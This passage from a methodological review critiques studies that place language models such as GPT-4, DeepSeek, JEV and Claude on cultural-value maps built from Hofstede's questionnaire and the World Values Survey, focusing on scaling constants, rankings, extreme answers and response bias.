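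The models were also far apart from each other. The investor Tunguz (2026) notes in *AI Worldviews* that GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were in almost the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, were at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis. He attributes the closeness of the first pair to similar training data and human raters, and the distance between the second pair to different choices in the later stages of training. He also suggests that companies consider a model's worldview before buying the model.

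Not all of that follows from the map. Two models can share a position while giving quite different answers, so GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 may be less alike than they look. The distance between the two DeepSeek models is better evidence of a difference, since identical answers always give identical positions. But question wording could explain at least part of that distance, and a few questions with two or three options could explain much of the rest. Before attributing the gap to training, one would want to know which of the ten answers differed and whether they still differed when the questions were rephrased.

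Newstream reports that DeepSeek was the most secular of all, while Il Post singles out DeepSeek V3.2 as particularly conservative on issues such as abortion and gay marriage. Both reports can be right, because they may refer to different versions. A position therefore describes at most one version of a model, questioned in one way. "DeepSeek's values" or "Chinese models' values" is an average over products that may have little in common.

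Nguyen and Ahmad's twelve models were also far apart, but their distances are in different units from those of Tao and colleagues. Both papers used the same rescaling constants, but Nguyen and Ahmad first standardised the answers by the spread of country averages, while Tao and colleagues used the spread of individual people's answers. Country averages vary much less than individual answers, so a single model's answer counts as more extreme on Nguyen and Ahmad's scale. Suppose again that a quarter of people trust others, and that the national shares have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A model that chooses "most people can be trusted" is 1.7 standard deviations above the average person but 5 standard deviations above the average country.

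This probably helps explain why GPT-4o-mini scored 6.05 on their self-expression axis and Qwen2.5-3B scored 3.96 on their secular-rational one. It also means that their GPT-4o result (3.66 and 0.18) is poor evidence of a successful replication, even though it is close to the 3.35 and 0.50 they quote from the earlier study. Eren and colleagues, who ran their analysis on individuals, come closer to repeating that study. The lean appears under both methods, but its size depends on which one is used.

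### The map as a summary of ten answers

Someone who accepts all these objections can still defend the map as a descriptive index, a fixed rule for turning ten answers into two numbers. It would then be a formative measure, like a consumer price index, which adds up the prices of bread, rent and petrol with fixed weights. GPT-4's position would summarize its answers, with the countries as reference points. This would not imply that GPT-4 has a trait called self-expression, so it wouldn't matter whether the ten answers are correlated across models.

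This defence is good but limited. It allows researchers to say that GPT-4's answers to these questions, when asked in English with this description, had an index much closer to Finland's than to Jordan's. They can also compare versions if they keep the wording, temperature and calculation fixed. If the next version of a model moved by two units, its developer would have a reason to look at what had changed. The regular audits that Tao and colleagues recommend could work this way.

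The comparison with prices also shows a weakness in applying the map to a model. Statisticians weight a price index by what households spend, so those households can learn something about their budgets from a rise in the index. The map's weights come from how people's answers correlate. For a model, those weights are arbitrary, and equal weights would be just as legitimate. An index with arbitrary weights can still be useful as a convention, but then readers would learn more from ten numbers in a table than from two on a map, and the table would take up hardly any more space.

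Tao and colleagues also treat a model's position on the map as more than a summary of its answers. They warn that people who write emails and posts with GPT's help may inadvertently express more trust in others and more support for gender equality than they otherwise would. That may well happen, but a purely descriptive index built from ten multiple-choice answers gives no grounds for predicting how a model drafts an email. One would have to collect emails written with GPT's help to test the prediction.

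An experiment by the Washington Post, described in Il Post, provides a small test of this kind of prediction for political questions. The newspaper asked chatbots about American issues such as campaign donations by companies. ChatGPT gave arguments associated with the Democrats on all the questions but one. Google's models gave bipartisan answers more than 90 percent of the time, although a Google model was one of the two beyond Sweden on The Economist's map. Grok, the most conservative model in The Economist's exercise, gave more left-wing answers than right-wing ones (40 percent compared with 33). The two newspapers may have tested different versions, and a handful of chatbots is too few for a correlation. Even so, someone using the map to guess which company's chatbot would be most even-handed about American politics would probably not have picked Google's.

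## Hofstede's questionnaire answered by language models

Hofstede's formulas need the average answers of a sample of people, so a researcher who applies them to a language model needs a substitute for the sample. The researcher also needs an answer to every question, and the questionnaire asks about bosses, health, nerves and national pride. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté report in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) that models often give no direct answer to such questions. They add that Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, entered a neutral 3 when this happened, which treats a missing answer as a moderate opinion.

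The English questionnaire from Geert Hofstede BV asks how important something would be "to you", but most researchers changed the question. A researcher can keep the original wording, ask about the people of a country, or give the model a role.

| What the researcher asks for | Example | What would show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | How important is it to you to have a boss you can respect? | No survey of people could |
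| An estimate of a country | How important is this to an average Chinese person? | A Chinese survey with a different average |
| A role | Imagine you are Chinese. How important is this to you? | Nothing definite, since Chinese people differ |

The three can produce different numbers. A sociologist can answer as the average Jordanian would without sharing that person's views, and only the answers she gives for herself are evidence of her own values.

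### Estimates of the average person

In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to estimate how an average person from the United States, China, Germany, Japan or Spain would answer the 24 questions. They began each question with a phrase such as "For an average Chinese" and avoided the second person because they didn't want to attribute an identity to ChatGPT. They used two English wordings and one in each country's own language. They repeated each question until they got a clear answer, so each score came from roughly one usable answer per question.

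The rewording is a sensible way to avoid refusals, but it no longer elicits the model's own answer. Cao and colleagues still present the results as evidence of ChatGPT's "underlying cultural background". In one test, they asked how important interesting work is to an average Chinese person. The answer rose from 1.5 to 2.5 after they supplied a correct description of the culture and fell to 1.0 after a false one. An estimate should change with information like this, but irrelevant text moved the answer even further, to 3.5, so the test doesn't settle much.

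The study's main finding is that ChatGPT matched American culture best. For each country, the study ranked the six dimensions by ChatGPT's scores and by the published scores, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.70 for the United States, which is not statistically significant with only six points (p = 0.12), and −0.77 for China with the same English wording.

Even a significant correlation would mean little, because each dimension has its own constant and Cao and colleagues set all six to zero. Other constants would order the dimensions differently. Constants that keep all five countries' scores between 0 and 100 can produce an American correlation anywhere from 0.20 to 0.94.

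Comparing countries on a single dimension avoids this problem because the constant is the same for all of them, which makes it the most reliable comparison in the study. On individualism, ChatGPT's answers in the first English wording gave China 52.5 and the United States 35. This reverses the well-known published order, in which the United States has one of the highest scores. When the question about China was in Chinese, China's score fell to −17.5, below that of the United States.

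Later models did better on individualism. Luther and Brown also reworded the questions to get answers in two 2025 studies, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* and its companion, *The American Ghost in the Machine*, where individualism was the dimension closest to the published data. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". As with the "average human being" in Tao and colleagues' prompts, an accurate answer would describe the whole world, so there would be no reason for it to match the United States.

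### Repeated answers in place of people

In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a Cultural Alignment Test from the questionnaire. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each question with five random seeds and averaged the answers. In one comparison, they asked the questions in English, Chinese or Arabic without assigning a role. In the other, they asked in English and told the models to act like a person from the United States, China or an Arab country.

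Running more than five seeds would probably have added little, because many of the five answers were identical, and for Llama 2 all of them were. When asked in Arabic, GPT-3.5 chose the middle answer to 21 of the 24 questions. The formulas subtract one answer from another, so equal answers cancel out, and four of its six scores are just the formula's constant. An Arab population with such a score would have moderate views on average, but GPT-3.5 may simply have picked the middle option.

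To get more variety, Luther and Brown ran the questionnaire 20 times for each combination of model and prompt, because the manual requires at least 20 respondents, and set the temperature to 2 to imitate the breadth of a population. Six models in six conditions gave 17,280 answers. The companion study used the maximum temperature and 50 runs, the number the manual recommends.

However, the manual's minimum refers to separate respondents, and twenty runs are one model asked twenty times. A high temperature also spreads the answers regardless of how people disagree. If it made all five options equally likely, every question would average 3, and every score would again equal its constant.

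(*LLMs and Cultural Values* used a more cautious design. Its 332,640 answers come from ten models, 63 questions from two surveys, 11 languages, four prompts and 12 runs, with two of the runs at temperature 0 and ten at temperature 1. Across this range, the models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance.)

### Choosing the constants

Published country scores include constants that Hofstede never reported, so a model's distance from a country has no fixed value, as *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out. Other researchers calculated distances anyway. *CulturePark* (2024) chose constants that anchored the models' answers to Hofstede's old data, then measured how far the answers were from the same data. This anchoring removes part of the error before it is measured. The prompt also told the model that it was a chatbot "that knows culture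 very well", so the exercise tested the model's knowledge.

Luther and Brown chose constants that put the midpoint of their models' scores at 50. To compare a model with a country, they added up the absolute differences between the model's scores and the country's six published scores. They called a total of up to 90 a strong alignment and up to 120 a soft one. When prompted in English with no country named, four models aligned strongly with the United States. DeepSeek-V3 was the closest at 68.5 points, followed by DeepSeek-V3.1 at 76.25, GPT-5 at 76.75 and GPT-4o at 86.5.

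With this measure, the choice of constants can determine which model counts as more American. Suppose two models' answers add up to 20 and 60 on power distance before the constant is added, and the United States scores 40. With a constant of 20, the first model matches the United States exactly and the second is 40 points away. A constant of −20 reverses these results.

An imaginary model that scored the midpoint of 50 on every dimension would be 109 points from the United States, which already counts as a soft alignment, and 159 from China. The six real models also averaged 109 from the United States, so as a group they were no closer to it than this baseline. But they were much further from China, at an average of 225, and the four strong alignments were clearly closer than the baseline. The newer models probably lean somewhat American, but less than the labels suggest.

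Of the eight models in the companion study, five were closest to the United States among six countries. DeepSeek-V3 was now 97.1 points away and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 52.13, which reversed their earlier order. The constants had changed because they depend on which other models and prompts are in the study, and the number of runs had also changed. The results don't show how much each change contributed to the reversal.

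GPT-4 was an exception in both studies. In the first, it was closer to China (127.75) than to the United States (191.75), and in the second, it was closest to Iran. This fits the earlier report by Masoud and colleagues that GPT-4 handled Chinese culture better than American culture. They repeated that conclusion in the version published in 2025. GPT-4's results count against the idea that all OpenAI's models share one American profile.

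### Rankings instead of distances

Masoud and colleagues lacked the constants, so they compared rankings. For each dimension, they checked whether a model put the three regions in the same order as the published scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, this is the number of pairs of regions in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three, the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for the published order to −1 for the reverse.

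Comparing the order of the regions is better than measuring distances, because a constant shared by all three regions can't change their order. But three regions give very little information. If the orders were random, the average tau over six dimensions would have an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.26. GPT-4's average was 0.11, both with roles and without, which is indistinguishable from random ordering.

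The preprint's figures also contain errors. Applying the individualism formula to GPT-4's listed answers in its three roles gives 91 for the United States, 0 for the Arab countries and −28 for China. This matches the published order, so tau should be 1, but the preprint gives 0.33. For GPT-3.5, it reports an average of −0.39 under the default settings and 0.39 under another pair of settings, and concludes that the settings matter a great deal. However, the answer tables for both cases are identical, so at least one average must be wrong. The study is useful mainly as an early example of comparing countries within one model.

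### When language stands for nationality

In the comparison without roles, Masoud and colleagues assumed that a model's nationality matched the language of the prompt. Before ChatGPT's release, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) used the same idea in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*. They turned Hofstede's questions into sentences with a missing word, such as "important" or "unimportant", and had three models fill the gap in 13 languages, each standing for one country. The results differed between languages but matched the surveys only weakly.

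Zhong and colleagues likewise found that the same model could show different values in Chinese and English. This may not reflect a cultural difference, since translated questions may mean slightly different things, or the model may be worse at one of the languages. Zhong and colleagues also found larger differences between sizes of the same model than between Llama 2 and its competitor Mixtral.

Cao and colleagues reported that answers matched most countries better when the prompt was in the country's own language. Newer studies mostly count against switching languages as practical advice. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that naming a culture helped more than changing the language, and that doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Luther and Brown found that naming the country reduced the total distance by 18.7 percent in English but only 4.9 percent in Chinese. Naming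 the country can fail even in English, as when the companion study told eight models to answer for France and all eight came out closer to the United States.

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested the language assumption on JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for every answer option instead of generating text. When no respondent was described, switching from English to Arabic moved JEV in the direction of the published Saudi–American difference on only one of the six dimensions in the main version of the test, and on three or four in the other versions. Random guessing would match the direction on three dimensions on average.

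### Two personas of one model

Asseri and Asseri also gave JEV descriptions of respondents. They used 12 personas for each country, which specified the country alone or with a gender, an age group or both, so every Saudi persona had an American counterpart. With each persona, and without one, they asked the 24 questions in both languages and in eight request formats, 30 times each, for a total of 288,000 answers. JEV's answers hardly changed between repetitions, and Asseri and Asseri treated the matched personas, not the repeated calls, as the units of analysis.

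Geert Hofstede BV's rules require matched samples from at least two societies and forbid comparisons of individuals. No language model study meets these rules literally, because one model answers for everyone, but some studies come closer than others.

| Study | What stays the same | What the researchers compare | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Model and survey questions | Estimates for five countries, each with its own published profile | ChatGPT's beliefs about countries |
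| Masoud and colleagues | Model and survey questions | The order of three roles or three languages with the published order | Portrayals, or effects of language |
| Luther and Brown | Survey questions | Each model's scores with published country scores | Estimates of an average person, with or without a named country |
| Asseri and Asseri | Model, questions, language, gender and age | Saudi with American personas, then the gap with the published gap | JEV's portrayals of two nationalities |

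JEV's portrayals of a young Saudi woman and a young American woman can count as matched because the two prompts differ only in nationality. Subtracting the American score from the Saudi one cancels the constant. This is a good answer to Hofstede's worry that something besides nationality might explain the difference.

However, the descriptions are matched only on what the prompt mentions. Hofstede compared people with the same employer and kinds of job. "A young female from Saudi Arabia" has no stated occupation, education or income, and JEV may associate different ones with the two countries. Adding these details to the descriptions would be an easy improvement.

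Asseri and Asseri used Hofstede's scores only as a benchmark for the direction and size of the difference between the countries. If d lists the six Saudi-minus-American differences in JEV's scores and h lists the published ones, they calculate

share = (d · h) / |h|²

discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|

The share measures how far JEV moves along the published direction, and the discrepancy also includes movement in other directions. A perfect match would have a share of 100 percent and a discrepancy of 0. In English, the share was 87 percent and the discrepancy was 62 percent. In Arabic, the share was 62 percent and the discrepancy was 60 percent.

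| Dimension | Published difference | JEV's difference in English |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +36.8 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 |
| Masculinity | −2 | +9.6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 |

Individualism accounts for about 63 percent of the high share, and power distance for another 26 percent. Long-term orientation moved in the wrong direction because the Saudi personas were prouder of their nationality and cared more about doing a service to a friend, both of which the formula counts as short-term.

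The benchmark behind the 62 percent discrepancy is itself uncertain. Asseri and Asseri list a second set of Saudi scores, published by Almutairi and colleagues in 2021. Taken at face value, these scores differ from Hofstede's by 56 points, and JEV's differ from Hofstede's by 59. At least some of JEV's apparent error could therefore be error in the survey data.

The smaller share in Arabic came mainly from the language of the survey questions. In a format that mixed the languages, Arabic questions lowered the share by about 30 percentage points, while an Arabic description of the respondent lowered it by only about 4. When asked whether firms should avoid giving people two bosses, Saudi and American personas differed in English but not at all in Arabic. Because there was only one Arabic translation, the cause could be Arabic in general or that translation's wording.

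The Arabic share also depended on how the task was worded. It dropped to 42 percent when the prompt described the respondent in the third person and asked which answer they would choose, compared with 62 to 72 percent in the other formats. So asking a model to estimate a person's answer can give different results from assigning it that person's role.

These differences show how JEV portrays the two nationalities, not JEV's own culture. If JEV tends to rate everything as important, or to favour equality at work, that tendency affects both personas. The subtraction removes it, along with the constant, to the extent that it affects them equally. The remaining difference is the effect of replacing "American" with "Saudi". The portrayals may be stereotyped. For example, older Saudi personas scored 88 points lower on masculinity than young ones, a larger gap than any JEV showed between the countries.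 The age gap among American personas was similar.

The answers without a persona come closer to being JEV's own. In English, they were 0.08 of the way along a line from its average American persona to its average Saudi persona, but 61 points away from that line, which is 100 points long. JEV's default answers therefore resemble its portrayal of Americans more than its portrayal of Saudis, but aren't very close to either. Their distance from actual Americans' answers is unknown, because calculating it would require constants that Hofstede didn't publish.

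## Claude's answers compared with the averages of 90 countries

Questions from the World Values Survey need no unpublished constants, so a researcher can compare a model's answers with those of each country, one question at a time, without using dimensions. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles by which the model judges and revises its own answers. Pourdavood asked whether those principles give Claude the values of one culture. He concludes that Claude most resembles northern European and English-speaking countries, but that its answers to most of the questions fall outside the range of the country averages.

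The second finding is less surprising than it sounds, because Claude is a single respondent and he compared it with averages.

### Fifty-five divisive questions

Pourdavood started with 353 questions from the survey's latest wave (2017–2022) and ranked them by how much the national averages differ. He then picked 55 on morality, gender and family, religion, tolerance, political authority and the economy. He left out questions on which all countries agree, such as how important family is, because they would do little to show where Claude stands.

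He told Claude that it was completing a survey and should choose the option closest to its view. He asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. Of the 275 replies, 233 were usable and 41 (15 percent) were refusals, mostly to questions about religious belief and who it would accept as neighbours. Claude readily disagreed that men make better leaders than women, but often declined to say whether it believes in God.

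Claude gave at least two usable answers to 47 questions, and on 40 of them it gave the same answer every time. Divorce was the main exception, with answers of 10, 7, 7, 7 and 10. When Pourdavood removed the instruction about completing a survey, refusals rose to 44 percent. On the 33 questions that Claude answered both with and without the instruction, however, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.98. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet (0.956). Random variation is therefore a much smaller problem here than it was for many of Nguyen and Ahmad's models, although Pourdavood didn't reword the survey questions to see whether the answers changed.

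### Germany first, the United States fourteenth

For each country, Pourdavood correlated Claude's answers to 52 questions with the national averages on the same questions. Germany came first at 0.861, followed by the Netherlands (0.846) and New Zealand (0.844). The United States was only 14th, at 0.769, and Libya was last, at 0.284. (On the two-axis map, his calculation puts Claude almost level with Denmark at the far end of self-expression.)

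The order of the countries is more informative than the size of the correlations. Some questions have two options and others have eleven, so nearly everyone gives higher numbers on some questions than on others, and any two sets of raw answers will tend to correlate. Even a respondent who ticked the middle of every scale would correlate with everyone. Pourdavood seems to have used raw answers, since Claude correlated positively with all 89 countries. This could hardly have happened if he had first subtracted the all-country average from each answer, because the countries' differences from that average would have cancelled out.

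A correlation does not measure whether Claude's answers are more extreme than a country's averages. If Claude's answers rise and fall with Germany's averages, the correlation will be strong even if Claude's answers are always more extreme. Claude's answers can therefore correlate most strongly with Germany's averages and still lie outside the range of all 90 countries.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, had made a similar comparison with one of OpenAI's GPT models. They used 262 variables from the same wave of the survey, covering 94,278 people in 65 nations, and sampled 1,000 answers from GPT for each question. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 nations with suitable data, GPT's similarity to a nation correlated at −0.70 with that nation's cultural distance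 from the United States. It also correlated at 0.85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index. The title responds to researchers who call models "human-like" without saying which humans they mean, and the results support this objection well.

Atari and colleagues also describe GPT as an outlier among the nations, mainly because of its position on two of the first twenty principal components. Pourdavood likewise found that a diagram grouping similar countries put Claude at some distance even from its nearest neighbours. But an ordinary person would probably be an outlier too. Suppose countries account for 20 percent of the variance in people's answers, and set the total variance for each question at 1. The average squared distances per question are then

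person to own country's average = 0.8

one random country to another = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4

So a typical German is about 1.4 times as far from the German averages as two randomly chosen countries are from each other (the square root of 0.8 / 0.4). If one German were added to a chart of national averages, she would appear away from all of them, including Germany's. This explanation fits Claude, which nearly always gave the same answer to a question. It fits GPT less well if GPT's 1,000 answers to a question varied and the differences largely averaged out.

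### A majority beyond every average

Claude's answer fell outside the range of all 90 national averages on 31 of the 47 questions (66 percent). Pourdavood describes these answers as "positions that no human population holds". He tested this with confidence intervals, but the interval is a single point for any question that Claude always answered the same way.

Disagreement within a country pulls its average toward the middle of the scale. If 60 percent of a country's people answer 10 and 40 percent answer 5, the average is 8. A respondent who answers 10 is more extreme than the national average even though she agrees with most of the country.

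When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), Claude answered 10. The highest national average was 9.02. In the World Values Survey (2023), 847 of the 1,486 Germans who gave a valid answer also chose 10, so most of them were above every national average, including Germany's. A majority of respondents in Andorra chose 10 as well. In the United States, 10 was the most common answer, but the average was far lower because many respondents chose 1 or 5. Some people chose 10 even in Taiwan, where the most common answer was 1. The figures are from raw counts, without the survey's weights.

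| Country | Average | Answered 10 | Answered 1 | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.86 | 57% | 10% | 10 |
| Andorra | 8.03 | 53% | 6% | 10 |
| United States | 6.50 | 35% | 17% | 7 |
| Taiwan | 4.35 | 8% | 29% | 5 |

If Pourdavood had used medians, Claude's answer would have been exactly the German one.

An answer at the end of a scale lies beyond every national average unless everyone surveyed in some country gave that same answer. Claude gave such an answer to nine of the ten questions that Pourdavood presents as examples. The question about whether one would object to drug addicts as neighbours has only two options, coded 1 and 2, and the national averages run from 1.01 to 1.64. Claude answered 2, which is above all the averages, but any person's answer would also fall outside their range, because 1 is below all of them.

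His own figures also show how common some of Claude's answers are. On whether it is justifiable for parents to beat children, Claude answered 1, the end of the scale, and the lowest national average was 1.23. Anyone in that country who didn't answer 1 was at least one point away from it, so at most 23 percent can have chosen something else, and at least 77 percent gave Claude's answer. By the same reasoning, at least 74 percent did so in at least one country on whether equal rights for women are essential to democracy, and at least 69 percent on whether men make better political leaders. For drug addicts as neighbours, the figure in the most tolerant country was 64 percent.

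Claude's answer on income equality is the only one of the ten examples whose gap from the national averages doesn't come from choosing an end of the scale. Claude chose 2 on a ten-point scale, and the lowest national average was 4.37. Individual people also choose 1 and 2 on such scales, but Pourdavood doesn't report how many.

He acknowledges a ceiling effect, in that a gap of about one point at the end of a scale isn't equivalent to the same gap in the middle. He adds that the instruction to pick the option that "best represents your view" may have pushed Claude towards the ends. These are fair cautions about the size of the gap, but he still treats one respondent's answer and a nation's average as the same kind of thing.

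The answers would be unusual in some countries. According to Equaldex's *Justifiability of homosexuality*, a user-submitted summary of the survey, about four in five people in Iceland, Denmark and Sweden answered 8, 9 or 10, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Jordan.

### How many people lie outside the range

How often individuals lie beyond national averages depends on how much of the variation in answers is between countries. Call that share s. If answers follow a bell curve, the proportion of people who are more than k country-level standard deviations from the centre is

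proportion = 2 × [1 − Φ(k√s)]

Here a country-level standard deviation is the standard deviation of the national averages, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. With s = 0.2 and k = 2, k√s is 0.89 and the proportion is 37 percent. More than a third of the world's people would therefore be in a region of the chart that contains only about 5 percent of countries.

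Published estimates of s vary a lot. Hofstede's IBM data gave 4.2 percent, while the World Economic Forum put it at 16 to 21 percent for cultural values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three data sets covering up to 67 countries and found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. They rejected strong claims that culture determines values.

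The share also depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated it for 243 questions in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. It averaged 31 percent for questions about sexuality and 26 percent for religion, but only 9 percent for science and technology. Differences between countries did not outweigh differences within them in any of the areas they studied.

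The last column of the table uses k = 2.5, which is roughly how far out the most extreme of 90 countries would be in each direction.

| Basis for the share | Between countries | People beyond 2 country-level SDs | People beyond the most extreme countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's IBM data | 4.2% | 68% | 61% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 55% | 45% |
| Round figure used above | 20% | 37% | 26% |
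| Religion | 26% | 31% | 20% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 27% | 16% |

Pourdavood chose questions on which countries differ most, so the lower rows probably fit his study best. That choice counts in favour of his finding, because a person is less likely to fall outside the range of national averages when those averages are far apart. Even so, about one person in six would be outside it on a typical question about sexuality. In a country whose average is two country-level standard deviations towards the liberal end, more than a third of people would be beyond the most liberal national average.

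Careless answers and misunderstandings add to the variation within countries, so the shares for people's settled opinions are probably somewhat higher than these. But Pourdavood compared Claude with the answers people gave, errors included, and the published shares describe those answers. The bell curve is a bigger simplification, because it can't describe a question on which more than half of Germans chose the last option.

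### Thirty-one questions at once

One person's answer to a single question often falls outside the range of country averages, but Claude's answers fell outside it on 31 of 47 questions. If a person had a 26 percent chance of falling outside the range on each question, and the answers were unrelated, that person would fall outside it on about 12 questions on average. The chance of reaching 31 would be less than one in ten million.

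That calculation exaggerates how strange Claude is. Someone who accepts homosexuality is more likely to accept divorce and sex before marriage, so extreme answers tend to cluster. The two-option questions add to everybody's count, and some people prefer the ends of scales. A consistently liberal Dane with strong opinions might well reach 31. But she might also have doubts about living next to drug addicts or think that some crimes deserve death, and a few such answers could lower her count considerably. Arithmetic can't settle this because it depends on how each person's answers combine.

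Pourdavood's data set gives only the distribution of answers to each question in each country, so it doesn't show which combinations of answers individuals gave. With the survey's individual records, a researcher could count, for each respondent, the questions on which her answer is outside all the national averages and on the same side as Claude's. The two-option questions would need a separate count. If 5 percent of Danes reached Claude's total, Claude would resemble a fairly familiar sort of Dane. If no respondent in any country did, Claude would be unlike anyone in the survey, which would be more interesting than being unlike the averages.

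The records would also allow a fairer reading of the correlation with Germany. Based on Vader's index of how closely people match their own society, one could correlate each German's answers with the German averages and compare those correlations with Claude's 0.861. Claude might be more typical of Germany than most Germans are, since it lacks the quirks that make individuals differ from the national pattern.

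Pourdavood attributes Claude's extreme answers to its constitution. He suggests that training on people's ratings draws a model towards what the raters typically prefer, whereas a principle such as choosing the "least discriminatory" response can push it all the way to the end of the scale. This is plausible, and it would explain why Claude's answers go past those of the Western countries while GPT's, in the study by Atari and colleagues, mostly stayed near them. But the two studies used different questions, and averaging 1,000 varied answers would have moved GPT's results towards the middle of the scale. The Economist also found models from Google and Alibaba beyond Sweden, and neither company trained its model on Anthropic's constitution. Pourdavood says that he can't separate the constitution's effect from that of the training text.

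### The same advice in every country

Pourdavood also turned the 55 questions into requests for advice. For example, the question asking Claude to rate homosexuality became a request from a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out and whose family disagreed about how to respond. Another instance of Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each reply on the original survey scale. A human coder checked 40 of the replies, and the coder's scores differed from the model's by only 0.175 points on average.

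Advice leaves more room for qualification than a survey does. About 61 percent of the replies presented several views but leaned towards one, and 30 percent gave a clear recommendation. On questions about gender and family, 80 percent gave a clear recommendation. The model that rated the replies never gave more than 9 on a ten-point scale, so Claude's advice on homosexuality scored below the highest country average, 9.02. Pourdavood suspects that the rater avoided the ends of the scales, but a reply that takes the grandparents' objections seriously may also deserve less than a 10.

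He then added "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of twelve countries. In three-quarters of the 545 comparisons for which he had survey data, the position behind the advice didn't change. When it changed, it moved towards the named country's average 60 percent of the time. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, well below what researchers usually call small.

Pourdavood contrasts this with the larger shifts that Tao and colleagues got from GPT, though he notes that the models, questions and prompts differed. The difference in prompts seems particularly important, because Tao and colleagues asked for role-play. A parent writing from Egypt for help with a son hasn't asked Claude to speak as an average Egyptian. The advice is therefore better evidence of Claude's own leanings than role-play would be, and it is closer to what people use the model for.

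Whether Claude should have moved towards the Egyptian average is a separate question, because distance from national averages isn't a defect in itself. Every country is more accepting of beating children than Claude is, and few people would want Claude to become more accepting for that reason. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, therefore checks five models both for similarity to Western countries and for conflicts with human rights principles.

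The uniformity of Claude's answers would matter even if they were exactly average. Two Germans picked at random give the same answer on homosexuality about 36 percent of the time, while Claude gave the same answer in all five runs. If it had answered 8 every time, it would have been very close to the German average, but people asking Claude still wouldn't hear the range of opinions they would hear from their friends. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found a related problem in a multilingual model, whose moral judgements varied with the language without preserving the moral differences between countries.

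Relying on one model also makes mistakes more uniform. A young gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality may need to know whom he can safely tell, and encouragement to come out that would suit a Swede could put him in danger. If he asks several relatives and friends, some will probably think of the risk. If a widely used model's answer omits it, everyone in his position who asks that model may get the same bad advice.

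## Fifty-six models tested as if each were a person

Pourdavood compared Claude with countries. If a model resembles an individual, though, it should be compared with other models, and a dimension should appear in how their answers differ. For example, the models that rate abortion as most justifiable should also tend to rate God as least important.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models as if each were a person, though on personality and risk-taking instead of culture. They used a 300-question inventory of the Big Five personality traits and 24 measures of willingness to take risks, which included questionnaires and choices between gambles. Forty-six of the models have downloadable weights, and the other ten are proprietary models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.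 Each model answered every question in a fresh conversation at temperature 0 and counted as one respondent. Meyer and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people on the personality inventory and 1,507 people on the risk measures.

### Separating a trait from a habit

A good personality inventory measures each trait with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements. Someone with high neuroticism should agree with a forward-keyed statement such as "I worry about things" and disagree with a reverse-keyed one such as "I keep my cool". A respondent who agrees with both probably has a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the statement.

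Meyer and colleagues write a respondent's answer to a question as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the respondent's bias, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed question and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Over many questions the errors mostly cancel, which leaves

forward average = θ + b

reverse average = 2m − θ + b

A stronger trait raises the first average and lowers the second, while a stronger bias raises both. The invented example below uses a scale from 1 to 5. The three people differ only in their trait, and the three models differ only in their bias.

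| Respondent | Trait | Bias | Forward average | Reverse average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between the two averages is −1 across the people and +1 across the models. A researcher who asked only the forward-keyed questions would get scores of 2, 3 and 4 for both and couldn't tell the groups apart.

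Real respondents differ in both trait and bias. If the two are unrelated, the covariance between the averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so its sign reveals which varies more. The correlation ρ also gives the bias's share of the two variances combined:

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

### Opposite signs in people and models

The correlations between the forward and reverse averages were strongly negative in people and strongly positive in models for all five traits.

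| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

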